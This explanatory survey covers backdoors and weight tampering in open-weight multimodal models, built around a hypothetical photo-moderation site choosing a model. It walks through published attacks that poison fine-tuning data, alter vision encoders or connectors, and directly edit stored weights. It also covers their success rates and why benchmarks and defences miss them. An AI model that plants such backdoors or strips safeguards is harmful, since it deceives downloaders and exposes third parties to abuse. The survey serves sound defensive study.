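# Backdoors and weight tampering in open-weight multimodal models

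## What can be changed in a downloaded multimodal model, and what a backdoor is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to every input. A small current model has about two billion of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions. A multimodal model handles images, audio or video as well as text. The best-studied kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Companies and individuals download VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and screen uploads, and many publish altered versions for others to use.

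Weight tampering is any deliberate change to a model's parameters that its developer did not intend. It can add a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a secret signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger can be a word, image pattern, sound or situation. Tampering can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model, which requires no trigger.

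In a hypothetical case, a photo-sharing site has to choose a model to automatically screen uploads for pictures that break its rules. A large company has published a suitable VLM. A stranger, known only by an account name, has fine-tuned that model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) and put the result online, claiming that it gives quick one-word verdicts with the same accuracy. The site can download both versions. It has a few thousand old uploads labelled by human moderators, one engineer to do the checking, and no way to question the stranger.

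### From a picture to an answer

Suppose that a user uploads a photograph and the site's software passes it to the model with the question "Does this picture break the rules?" The first part of the model, the vision encoder, divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector then translates those lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model takes the translated patches and the words of the question as one sequence, and generates its answer piece by piece. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gives this account of Qwen2.5-VL, a public VLM, in which the patches enter the language model's input just as word units do. In symbols, with *I* for the image and *q* for the question:

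*v* = Encoder(*I*),  *z* = Connector(*v*),  answer = LanguageModel(*z*, *q*)

These parts differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a connector of 50 million parameters to join a vision encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion. They trained only the connector. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, the combined system answered 42.3% correctly without the images and 56.8% with them. Training a connector about one fifteen-thousandth the size of the language model was therefore enough to give it a limited ability to use images.

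Lee and colleagues also looked at where in the system a picture's content becomes recognisable. A simple classifier that read only the connector's output scored 0.96 at telling object from background, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. This result covers only one system and a simple distinction, but it suggests that the language model receives something close to a complete interpretation of the picture, and that a tampered encoder or connector could supply a false one to an unmodified language model.

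Commercial models are more complicated than the diagram. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the same three modules plus additional connectors that carry intermediate results from the vision encoder straight into the early layers of the language model. The team trained the main connector first and then all the parts together, so the language model's weights differ from those of the text-only model it began as. The newer Qwen3.5 was trained on text, images and video together, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) it still has a vision encoder that feeds a language model. Models that take sound have a similar design. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes one encoder for each type of input, followed by a stage that combines the results.

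A checker therefore needs to examine every part of the model. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), by researchers at Fudan University, Singapore Management University and the University of Melbourne, lists published attacks that altered the vision encoder alone, the connector alone, the language model and connector together, or the whole model.

An image generator runs in roughly the opposite direction. A text encoder turns the request into numbers, a second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Here the attacker's output would be a picture instead of a sentence. The parts are often stored in separate folders. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* uses the generator Stable Diffusion as an example, in which the decoder has its own configuration file and weights file.

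### What a download contains

Hugging Face runs the best-known public site for sharing models, and its file layout has become a common standard. A checkpoint, meaning a saved set of weights published for download, comes with several smaller files. The configuration file, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* calls the model's "blueprint", records the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar facts. The weights are stored in one or more files in the safetensors format. AMD's *Hugging Face format (safetensors format)* also lists the tokenizer files, which hold the rules for splitting text into numbered units, and an index that matches each named block of weights to the file containing it.

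| Item | What it holds | How a person can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Billions of numbers, often split over several files | Only by computation |
| Configuration and generation settings | The model's dimensions; defaults for producing answers | By reading |
| Tokenizer files | Rules for cutting text into numbered units | By comparison with the developer's copy |
| Chat template | Fixed text and markers that surround each question | By reading |
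| Program code (some models) | Instructions that run on the downloader's machine | By reading, before running anything |
| LoRA file (sometimes, separately) | A small set of weight changes to add to a named model | Only by computation |
| README | The publisher's own description | By reading, as a claim to verify |

Qwen lists the official download of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, one of the smallest models in its family, at 4.27 GB. Most of this is weights, about two billion numbers at two bytes each. The configuration is 1.51 kB and the chat template 5.5 kB, so an engineer can read both in a few minutes. A backdoor of the kind defined below is in the weights, which nobody can inspect by reading.

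Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends the safetensors format over pickle, an older format that it describes as insecure. A pickle file can run code when someone opens it. Safetensors removes that danger, but a safetensors file can still contain weights that someone has tampered with. A LoRA file needs its own inspection because it changes the behaviour of whatever model the user adds it to. Even a careful check of the public VLM does not cover the model a site runs after adding a stranger's LoRA file.

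### What a backdoor is

The idea dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, in *BadNets*, trained a classifier of American traffic signs that mistook more than 90% of stop signs with a particular sticker on them for speed limits, and otherwise performed about as well as a clean one. They considered the risk to someone who downloads a model from an online repository and retrains it for a new purpose, and found that part of the effect survived retraining on Swedish signs. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, extended the attack to models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned web pictures to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. Altering 300 of three million training examples was enough to backdoor one. Developers reuse CLIP's vision encoder in VLMs. LLaVA, an early open VLM, used it unchanged, as *From Pixels to Prompts*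 (2026) explains. From 2024 researchers attacked VLMs themselves, whose output is free text instead of a label. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes one of the first such attacks, TrojVLM, which altered only the connector.

The formal definition has changed little since. Write *F* for the original model and *F′* for the altered one. Let *T* be the operation that adds the trigger to an input, and *y*\* the output that the attacker wants. Then *F′* contains a backdoor if two conditions hold:

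1. On clean inputs, *F′*(*I*, *q*) ≈ *F*(*I*, *q*).
2. On triggered inputs, *F′*(*T*(*I*, *q*)) = *y*\*, where *F* would have answered differently.

The trigger may be in the image, the text or both. *y*\* can be a fixed sentence or a broader kind of behaviour. *BackdoorVLM* covers refusals, unwanted text added to an otherwise correct answer, compliance with harmful requests, the wrong name for an object, and a description of a different picture. In Lyu's experiments, the altered model inserted the attacker's phrase into an otherwise correct description of the image. On the photo site, *y*\* would be the verdict "pass".

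Researchers usually establish the ≈ in the first condition by comparing average scores, so individual answers may differ a good deal. The photo site also lacks the right *F* to compare with. Gu and colleagues compared their altered model with an honestly trained one. The site's equivalent would be the public VLM honestly fine-tuned on the stranger's examples, and no such model is available. Comparison with the public VLM itself can mislead, because honest fine-tuning changes behaviour too. In the *BackdoorVLM* experiments, the captioning score of Qwen2.5-VL went from 37.6 before fine-tuning to about 138 after it, and the researchers warn that this score can swing with the format and style of the answers. The size of the difference from the public model is therefore weak evidence for or against tampering.

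### Attack success rate and clean utility

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. Clean utility is how well the model does its ordinary task on inputs without the trigger.

Suppose the stranger's model does contain a backdoor, and someone who knows the trigger runs the test. They add the trigger to 500 forbidden pictures and confirm that the original public VLM still flags all of them. The stranger's version lets 490 through, so the ASR is 490/500, or 98%. They then give both models 1,000 ordinary pictures. The original classifies 790 correctly and the stranger's version 788, so accuracy falls only from 79.0% to 78.8%.

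If the 500 pictures in the first test had included some that the original model already let through, its ordinary mistakes would have counted as successes for the attacker. Such mistakes can be common. The unaltered LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests in *BackdoorVLM* when no trigger was present. An ASR means little unless it is reported with the same figure for the original model or for inputs without the trigger.

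Papers also measure attack success rate (ASR) differently. Lyu counts an attack as successful when the exact target phrase appears in the output. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a review of 16 papers, found that others use shifts in image search results or a judgement of whether the model complied, and that some don't report the loss of clean accuracy. A 98% ASR in one paper therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack than a 90% ASR in another.

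### Why an ordinary benchmark misses it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and practically none of them will contain a trigger that one stranger invented. The score therefore measures only clean utility. If one of the site's 1,000 pictures did contain the trigger, the score would change by at most a tenth of a percentage point. An accuracy near 79% typically varies by about 1.3 points either way depending on which 1,000 pictures are selected, so the drop from 79.0% to 78.8% would not raise suspicion.

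The attacker also plans for the user's acceptance test, which Gu and colleagues include in their definition of the attack. The user rejects a model that scores too low, so the attacker's first goal is a good score. In Gu's experiment with handwritten digits, the error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell. Results for VLMs are much the same. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, one of Lyu's altered models scored 65.9, compared with 66.1 for the clean model, and had an ASR of 99.5%.

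Another weakness of multimodal benchmarks is that a model can answer many of the questions without the image. Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 answered 42.3% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with no image, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. Much of such a score comes from the wording of the questions and general knowledge, so a change to the model's visual processing would affect it only slightly.

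More questions of the same kind would not help much, since the possible words, patterns and scenes that could serve as a trigger have no practical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives theoretical support for this. It defines a backdoor as black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the models can tell the altered one from an unaltered one. It also defines a stricter, white-box version, in which the algorithm has the model's complete description, and gives constructions that satisfy each definition. The white-box constructions apply to networks far simpler than a VLM, and the attackers in the experiments above used less elaborate methods. Inspecting a real download may therefore still reveal a backdoor, but a clean result from any particular test cannot prove that there is none.

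### Two adversaries with different victims

The photo site has to worry about an adversary who alters a model and passes it on, harming the people who use the model and those who depend on them. The adversary must hide the change and preserve the model's clean utility so that the site is satisfied enough to install it. Afterwards, anyone who knows the trigger can post forbidden pictures past the filter. *BackdoorVLM* distinguishes attackers who control the training from those who can only slip altered examples into someone else's training data. In the second case, the stranger may have published the model in good faith, so a long record of honest work under the same account would be no protection.

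A different adversary downloads the public VLM, removes its safeguards and keeps the result. This adversary is also the user and knows what has changed, so there is no one to deceive and a trigger would serve no purpose. Clean utility matters only because the adversary wants a capable tool. The victims are third parties, such as people depicted in abusive images or targets of a fraud that the model helps to prepare. The photo site's checks cannot address this problem, because the altered copy may never leave the adversary's computer. The developer can still affect the outcome, but only before releasing the weights.

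Both adversaries change the weights, unlike an uploader who changes only the picture. Jain and colleagues write a model's output as *F*(*X*; *θ*), where *X* is the input and *θ* the weights. In input-level evasion, the attacker searches for an altered *X* that gets past the safeguards, while *θ* stays as the developer left it. An uploader could try this against the photo site whichever version the site installs, without the stranger's help.

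## Backdoors put in by training

Most published backdoors in VLMs come from fine-tuning, the process developers normally use to adapt a model to a new task. The attacker chooses some of the training examples to implant the backdoor, and sometimes changes the training procedure as well. An attacker can also edit the stored weights directly, without any training.

### How training ties a trigger to an output

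A fine-tuning example for a VLM consists of an image, a question and the answer the trainer wants. The training program calculates how probable the model makes that answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. It repeats this over thousands of examples, and the calculation is the same for honest and malicious examples.

Suppose the stranger in the photo-site case had 20,000 moderation examples and altered 200 of them, each time adding a trigger to a forbidden picture and changing its verdict to "pass". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that an attacker has altered, is then 1%. The other 19,800 examples train the model to judge pictures correctly. Many of them show forbidden pictures without the trigger, which trains the model not to pass such pictures in general. Only the trigger consistently distinguishes the altered pictures from these, so the easiest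 way for the model to fit both groups is to let its verdict depend on the trigger.

*BackdoorVLM* writes the quantity that training minimises as a sum:

total error = error on ordinary examples + *λ* × error on altered examples

The factor *λ* sets how much the altered examples count. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested different weightings on LLaVA. With all the weight on triggered pictures, the model also gave the attacker's output on 90% to 100% of ordinary pictures, which any user would notice. With no weight on triggered pictures, the ASR was 2% or less. With a balance of the two, the ASR was 98% to 100%, and the model gave the attacker's output on at most 1% of ordinary pictures. The ordinary examples therefore keep the backdoor hidden.

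The link between trigger and output is partly visible inside the model. *BackdoorVLM* mapped which parts of a picture most strongly activated the vision encoder of a backdoored LLaVA model. When the picture contained a small trigger, the activation concentrated sharply on that spot. The paper shows this for only two pictures, and someone checking the model could see it only if the picture already contained the trigger.

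### Control of the data or of the whole training run

*BackdoorVLM* sorts ten published attacks on VLMs by how much the attacker controls. In six of them, the attacker only adds altered examples to data that somebody else trains on. An honest trainer treats all examples alike, so *λ* is 1. The trainer also decides which parts of the model to change and how long to train. In the other four attacks, the attacker runs the training and can choose *λ* and add terms to the sum, such as a penalty for behaving differently from the original model on ordinary pictures.

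If someone slipped altered examples into a dataset, anyone who has the dataset can search for them. A stranger who ran the whole training hands over only weights. Even if the stranger also published a clean dataset, it would prove little, because the download does not show which examples were used in training.

An attacker can plant several backdoors in a model by tampering only with its fine-tuning data. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could study the public vision encoder inside a VLM and add altered examples to the fine-tuning data, while the trainer followed the developers' official procedure. They put four triggers into one model, each with its own output. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, another open VLM, between 98.1% and 99.4% of triggered pictures produced the output assigned to their trigger. Older methods tended to confuse the triggers. In one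 test on MiniGPT-v2, an older method produced the right output for 25% of triggered pictures and an output assigned to one of the other three triggers for 61%.

A checker who finds and blocks one trigger should therefore not assume it was the only one. But the attack depends on the trainer leaving the public encoder unchanged. LLaVA's developers did so, but the Qwen team trained all parts of Qwen3-VL together.

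### Twelve attacks under the same conditions

Since papers on single attacks are hard to compare, the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark, published in November 2025, tested 12 attacks in the same set-up. Three put the trigger in the text, five in the image and four in both. The researchers fine-tuned two models of about seven billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 20,000 ordinary examples (captions, questions about photographs, and dialogues) plus enough altered ones for a poisoning rate of about 1%. They updated the language model and the connector but not the vision encoder. The attacks left the training procedure unchanged, so the tests show what altered data can do alone.

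The benchmark covers five attacker goals. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR for each goal and type of trigger, across both models. Some attacks suit only some of the goals.

| Goal | What the model does when the trigger is present | Text triggers | Image triggers | Text and image together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Refuses to answer | 99.9–100% | 0–99.9% | 99.8–100% |
| Malicious injection | Adds the attacker's text to a normal answer | 99.6–100% | 0–93.5% | 99.1–100% |
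| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | 99.7–100% | 31.0–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Concept substitution | Calls one thing by the name of another | 18.2–77.5% | 0–70.2% | 26.5–77.5% |
| Perceptual hijack | Describes a picture of the attacker's choice | 97.6–99.7% | 0.6–98.9% | 96.2–99.1% |

Text triggers worked almost every time. Excluding concept substitution, the lowest of the 24 results was 97.6%, from about 200 altered examples. The researchers attribute this to VLMs giving more weight to written instructions than to image content.

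How much this matters depends on who can write text that reaches the model. On the photo site, uploaders supply only the picture and the site's software writes the question, so an uploader could not use a text trigger unless the site also passed along captions or comments. The site's engineer should therefore worry mainly about images. A public chatbot accepts text from anyone, so whoever checks it should start with text triggers.

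The success of image triggers depended on the pattern and the model. Small patches mostly failed. One used for targeted refusal succeeded 0% of the time in LLaVA and 5.2% in Qwen2.5-VL. Patterns that changed a large area of the picture worked much better, but unevenly. One produced the attacker's added text on 93.5% of triggered pictures in LLaVA and 29.9% in Qwen2.5-VL. The lowest jailbreak success rate, 31%, overstates the effect of the weakest triggers, because the same altered models also complied with 13% to 28% of harmful requests without a trigger.

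When the researchers raised the poisoning rate to 5%, a small patch of the kind that had failed at 1% produced refusals on 99.3% of triggered pictures. A stranger who prepares the training data can choose any rate, so the failures at 1% should not reassure the photo site. Those results are more relevant to an attacker who has to smuggle examples into someone else's dataset.

Concept substitution was much weaker with every type of trigger. The model has to describe the picture normally while changing one idea in it, which is harder to learn than a fixed refusal. A partly effective backdoor could still be useful to someone who can upload the same forbidden picture several times, and it is harder to catch. If a trigger works 18% of the time, a checker who had the right trigger would need about 15 triggered pictures for a 95% chance of seeing the substitution at least once. The checker might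 then dismiss it as an ordinary mistake, since models without backdoors also misname objects.

In attacks that used a word and an image pattern together, the word usually accounted for nearly all of the effect. In LLaVA, the word alone triggered refusals every time, while the image pattern alone never did. Concept substitution depended more on the combination. One such attack on LLaVA succeeded 22.6% of the time with the word alone, 9.7% with the image alone and 36.4% with both. Searching for suspicious words could therefore expose many backdoors that were designed to require an image as well.

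A checker can learn almost nothing from a backdoored model's results on ordinary inputs. LLaVA's score on questions about photographs fell from 76.7 before fine-tuning to about 75.2 after it, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 83.1 to about 81.7. The benchmark includes no model fine-tuned without an attack, but models on which the attack failed can serve as the comparison. LLaVA scored 75.3 after an attack that never produced a refusal and 75.2 after one that always did, so the small loss seems to come from the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

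A tampered model can even look safer than the original when both are tested on a standard set of harmful requests. The original LLaVA complied with about a third of the harmful requests. After most of the successful jailbreak attacks, the model complied with none of these requests when the trigger was absent. The training mixture probably paired untriggered harmful requests with refusals.

The researchers also tested which part of the model has to change, using a small image trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. For refusals, ASR was above 99% whether they fine-tuned the vision encoder alone, the language model alone, the language model with the connector, or everything. For the harder goals, training the encoder gave 85.6% for perceptual hijack and 41.4% for concept substitution, while training the language model gave 45.7% and 64.0%. This roughly fits the different jobs of the two parts. Training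 only the small weight changes of a LoRA file, for the language model and connector, gave between 82.3% and 99.6% across the five goals.

### The vision encoder

An attacker who alters a vision encoder may affect many models at once, because developers reuse a few public encoders and often leave them unchanged. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) studies an attacker who has a clean copy of the encoder and 5,000 images, but knows nothing about the VLM that will later use the encoder. The attack, BadVision, is a perceptual hijack. It trains the encoder to turn any picture with an invisible trigger into nearly the same numbers as one picture the attacker chose. The rest of the VLM works normally, so it fluently describes the attacker's picture and answers follow-up questions to match. On the photo site, an upload with the trigger would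 get the verdict that fits the attacker's picture.

Liu and Zhang altered two public encoders, CLIP and EVA, and tested them inside LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The attack success rate was 98% to 100% on five sets of photographs. Across eight benchmarks, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6% in LLaVA, while scores on ordinary pictures fell by 1.4 points on average. The altered encoder also worked in a larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without further training. As a control, Liu and Zhang searched for a similarly faint pattern that would have the same effect on the unaltered encoders. This pattern worked on 10% to 53% of pictures with CLIP and at most 3% with EVA, so most of the effect came from the changed weights.

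Someone who has the original encoder can detect this attack by comparing outputs. On ordinary pictures, the altered CLIP's output had a similarity of about 0.95 to the clean encoder's, where 1 means identical, and the altered EVA's had a similarity between 0.85 and 0.88. If a publisher claims to have used a public encoder unchanged, any difference contradicts the claim. A detector built to find backdoored encoders without a clean copy missed both. Cruder attacks are easier to notice. An older method that Liu and Zhang applied to CLIP ruined LLaVA's performance on ordinary pictures.

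BadVision's near-perfect success rate depends on the attacker's freedom to design the trigger and the encoder to suit each other. *BackdoorVLM* re-ran BadVision with its own standard trigger and measured an ASR of 52.7%, but this removed part of the method, so it is not a like-for-like replication. BadVision's threat model also assumes that developers will leave the encoder unchanged, and the main experiments do not show how much of the backdoor would survive if developers trained it further.

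### The connector

Altering the connector takes the least compute because it is so small. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls all the training data and the whole training run, but changes only the connector. The altered model inserts a fixed word, sentence or web address into its answers. The ASR was 97.5–99.7% in BLIP-2, an open VLM from 2023, and 95.6–98.6% in MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, two other models from that year. Scores on ordinary questions stayed within about 1.6 points of the clean model's.

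Lyu and colleagues found that the trigger region alone could set off the backdoor. The ASR stayed high when they blanked out 99% of the image information entering the connector and kept only the part containing the trigger. When they trained on the mixture of examples without an extra term to protect the meaning of the text, the model sometimes repeated the attacker's phrase or produced nonsense such as "eating a spoon". A less skilled attacker might leave such evidence in the output, but only on triggered pictures.

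TrojVLM requires the data used to fine-tune the victim model, which a stranger on a model-sharing site often would not have. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes VLOOD, an attack that does not need this data. It starts from the finished model and uses 3,000 public image–text pairs from a different dataset, together with altered copies of those pairs. Like TrojVLM, VLOOD inserts a fixed phrase, and its ASR was between 97.7% and 99.9%.

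Training on unfamiliar data lowered BLIP-2's scores on two sets of questions about photographs, from 45.0 to 39.4 and from 66.1 to 60.9, although its captions were about as good as before. A checker who compared the original and altered models would see this drop and have grounds for suspicion, but not proof. Simpler backdoor methods using the same data lowered the scores about as much or more, and Lyu and colleagues do not report a fine-tuning run without a backdoor for comparison. The backdoor was much easier to notice when the model was trained without VLOOD's additional terms, because the attacker's phrase then appeared in 62.7% of captions for ordinary pictures.

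Some models use a single connector design for several kinds of input. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests three that accept images, sound and text, namely PandaGPT, NExT-GPT and ChatBridge. The attacker is a supplier who publishes only a connector, while the victim downloads the encoder and language model from official sources. The supplier trains the connector on altered examples of one kind of input, say images, so that outputs in a small region make the language model produce a fixed phrase. Later the attacker adjusts another kind of input, such as a sound clip, until the connector maps it into the same region. A site that has disabled image uploads could therefore still be vulnerable to a backdoor trained with images.

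When the attacker trained and activated the backdoor with the same kind of input, the attack success rate was at least 99.5%, and up to 99.9% in PandaGPT and NExT-GPT. When the two kinds differed, the rate was 95% or more for most combinations. The exceptions were backdoors trained on sound and activated by images (74.5% in PandaGPT, 89% in ChatBridge), trained on text and activated by images (92.5% in PandaGPT), and trained on images and activated by sound (61% in ChatBridge). The models never produced the attacker's phrase on ordinary inputs.

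Wang and colleagues describe the altered weights as close to the clean ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction, was 0.998 for the backdoor trained on images and above 0.97 for those trained on sound or text. These scores make the changes look smaller than they are. By another measure in the paper, the weights moved by 6% of their overall size for images, 24% for sound and 21% for text. Anyone with the clean connector would see at once that the files differ, but a third party's new connector may have no clean version to compare with, in which case the similarity score is of no use.

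The cross-modal result is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it first appears, because the researchers' own control nearly matched it. When they used a clean connector and adjusted only the inputs, the target phrase appeared for 81.5% of images, 98.5% of sound clips and 99.2% of text inputs. With a connector that had a backdoor trained on images, the rates were 99.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%. The tampering added 18 points for images and less than one point for sound and text. An attacker who can compute inputs this precisely hardly needs the backdoor for sound or text. The researchers also made the "text" inputs by changing the encoded numbers directly, so nobody could type them as sentences, and they tested only one target phrase, which was harmless.

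The same study re-ran TrojVLM on PandaGPT and measured an ASR of 39%, far below the figures in the original paper. The model, data and computing budget all differed, so the re-run does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that a checker should not read a published ASR as the probability that a similar attack would work on a different model.

### The whole model

BadToken assumes the most powerful attacker of the group, a malicious developer or service provider who can change every part of the VLM. To avoid the conspicuous fixed phrases of earlier attacks, Yuan and colleagues designed a backdoor that either swaps one word for another in an otherwise normal answer, such as "cat" for "dog", or adds text to it. The trigger has no effect if the word to be swapped would not have appeared in the answer. This makes the backdoor harder to find, since a tester could apply the right trigger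 to the wrong pictures and see no change.

In LLaVA's captions, the average ASR was 97.4% for swapped words and 99.6% for added text. In short answers to questions, the averages were only 65.2% and 28.2%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low figure for added text to the brevity of the answers. The photo site's one-word verdicts are more like short answers than captions, so the lower figures are more relevant to it. Success also depended on which words were swapped. In short answers, swapping "dog" for "cat" worked 90% of the time and "apple" for "elephant" 37%. Each test used 100 pictures, so a result like 37% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

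Ordinary captions scored slightly lower than the clean model's, and the attacker's word or text appeared without the trigger in at most 4% of cases. When the researchers kept the vision encoder fixed and trained the rest of the model, the ASR fell from 98% to 26% for swapped words and from 100% to 48% for added text. An encoder that matches the official copy would therefore have ruled out the strongest version of this attack, but a 26% chance of a swapped word is still too high for a moderation system.

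Other researchers got weaker results for swapped words. When *BackdoorVLM* re-ran BadToken, concept substitution succeeded in 25.7% of cases with the trigger and also appeared in 20.3% of cases without it. BadToken still produced refusals 99.9% of the time. After that attack, LLaVA's score on ordinary questions fell from 76.7 to 65.6, a drop that a simple comparison with the original model would expose. The benchmark used its own trigger and add-on weight changes, so here too the set-up may account for much of the gap. Across the published work, attacks reliably produce refusals and fixed phrases, but precise changes of meaning seem to need more careful preparation by the attacker.

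### Image generators, speech models and robots

There is much less evidence on image generators, and the success rates above all concern models that answer in text. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports backdoor vulnerabilities in unified autoregressive models, a newer design in which one network handles text and images as a single sequence of units. It cites 2023 work by Zhai, Dong and colleagues, who concluded that poisoned training data can easily backdoor diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Wang and colleagues' connector study included NExT-GPT, which can generate pictures, but they measured only its text. Someone choosing an image generator should treat trained backdoors as possible, without assuming that the 98% or 99% figures for VLMs apply.

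The closest evidence for speech comes from the sound experiments in the connector study by Wang and colleagues. A backdoor they trained on sound and activated with sound reached 99.8% in PandaGPT. But the clips were recordings of everyday events, and the researchers adjusted the numerical features computed from each clip, not the recording itself. They did not test whether a sound played in a room would activate the backdoor, or whether the attack would succeed in a model that transcribes speech or holds a spoken conversation.

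Research on backdoors in robot control has so far relied mostly on results from VLMs that describe a scene in words. Yuan and colleagues simulated a driving assistant, where changing "red" to "green" in the description of a traffic light could cause an accident. *BackdoorVLM* lists another attack, BadVLMDriver, that uses physical triggers against driving systems built on VLMs. Liu and Zhang warn that robots could inherit an altered vision encoder, and a version of BadVision designed only to disrupt caused a 98.7% error in LLaVA's visual understanding. They tested on captioning and question-answering benchmarks, not robots. A robot-control model outputs movements and corrects them as the camera view changes. A wrong reading of one image might therefore cause a collision or might disappear in the next frame, and researchers can't tell which from an ASR measured on text answers.

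## Backdoors put in by editing stored weights

A finished model's weights are numbers stored in a file or in a computer's memory, and someone who can write to either can change them. An attacker who works out which numbers to change can make a trigger produce a chosen output without poisoning any training data.

A simplified version of the photo site's model shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose that one internal value, *s*, stays near 0 for almost every picture and rises to 5 when a picture contains one unusual pattern. The model multiplies *s* by a weight *w* and adds the result to its score for the verdict "pass":

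score for "pass" = evidence from the rest of the picture + *w* × *s*

When *w* is 0.01, the pattern adds 0.05 to the score and almost never changes the verdict. If someone overwrites *w* with 4, the pattern adds 20 and outweighs everything else. Pictures without the pattern score almost the same as before, because *s* is still close to 0 for them. A real model's calculation runs through many layers, so an attacker usually has to change more than one number.

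### Handcrafted backdoors

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, put backdoors into image classifiers by editing their stored weights. They found internal values that contributed little to the model's accuracy, then changed the weights around them so that the trigger activated those values, which made the attacker's label more likely. The attacker needs the complete model and 50 to 250 sample images, which can come from public sources. The edits took a few minutes in small networks and about an hour in a face-recognition network.

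The attack success rate was at least 96% in every altered model, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about three percentage points. The models recognised digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. None was multimodal, and all were far smaller than a vision-language model.

Several defences built for trained backdoors did poorly against handcrafted ones. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that pushes every image towards the same label. By using a larger trigger, Hong and colleagues cut its detection rate to 10% or less while keeping the attack success rate (ASR) above 98%. Fine-tuning on clean images lowered the ASR by about 11 points. Removing parts of the network that were inactive on clean images left an ASR of at least 81%, even when the defender accepted a five-point loss of accuracy. Handcrafted backdoors were harder to remove this way than trained ones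 in the house-number models, but easier in the photograph models.

Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can stop every backdoor of this kind, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt the edits to it. They compare the problem to finding a hidden function in compiled software. They also believe that for each backdoored network, some defence would detect the backdoor. They propose that the trainer supply a mathematical proof that the weights came from the agreed training, though this was not practical when they wrote.

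They also looked for unusual values in the altered weights and found that this rarely revealed the tampering. But in their main scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model and never has a clean copy. The photo site has a clean copy, which is the public VLM that the stranger started from.

### Editing tools turned to backdoors

Researchers developed model editing to correct facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Some methods treat parts of the model as a lookup table in which a phrase such as "the CEO of Apple" retrieves a name. They adjust the weights so that the phrase retrieves a different name. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to make a trigger word retrieve the attacker's output.

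BadEdit tested its attack on two text-only models, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and on no multimodal model. The attacker needs the weights and 15 examples. Editing took two minutes for GPT-2-XL and just over six for GPT-J. Backdooring GPT-2-XL by ordinary fine-tuning took more than two hours and 67,349 examples. Across four tasks, the attack success rate was between 96.4% and 100%.

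The edits had almost no effect on ordinary performance. GPT-J answered 55.6% of a set of reading-comprehension questions correctly before the edit and 55.5% after it. Backdooring it by ordinary fine-tuning instead lowered the score to 40.2%. A benchmark is therefore even less likely to expose a backdoor added by editing than one added by fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on clean data did not work well as a countermeasure to BadEdit. The attack success rate afterwards was still between 82.5% and 100%, depending on the model and task. The attack does leave a trace in the weights, since it changed about 2% of the parameters in GPT-2-XL and 3% in GPT-J, all in a few layers.

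*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case for image generators. The researchers edited Stable Diffusion so that a trigger phrase in the request produced a picture of an object the attacker had chosen. The attacker needs the weights but no images or training, and the edit took one second. An image classifier identified the attacker's object in all 1,000 pictures generated from a triggered request. In the same comparison, three older attacks that relied on training had success rates of 47.5%, 69.8% and 98.4%. The test covered one trigger, one target and a simple request.

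EvilEdit changed 2.2% of the parameters in the denoising network, all in the layers that bring in the meaning of the prompt. Average image quality barely changed. Given the same ordinary prompt and starting noise, the original and edited models produced slightly different images, with an average difference of 0.16 on a scale where 0 means identical. Someone with the original model could run this comparison to look for tampering, but any legitimate fine-tuning would also change the images.

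Fine-tuning again did little to remove the backdoor. After 1,500 steps of further training, the ASR was still "up to 90%" according to one part of the paper and "up to 80%" according to another. The researchers also put five backdoors into one model with an ASR of 99.5%, but each additional backdoor made the model's ordinary pictures differ more from the original model's.

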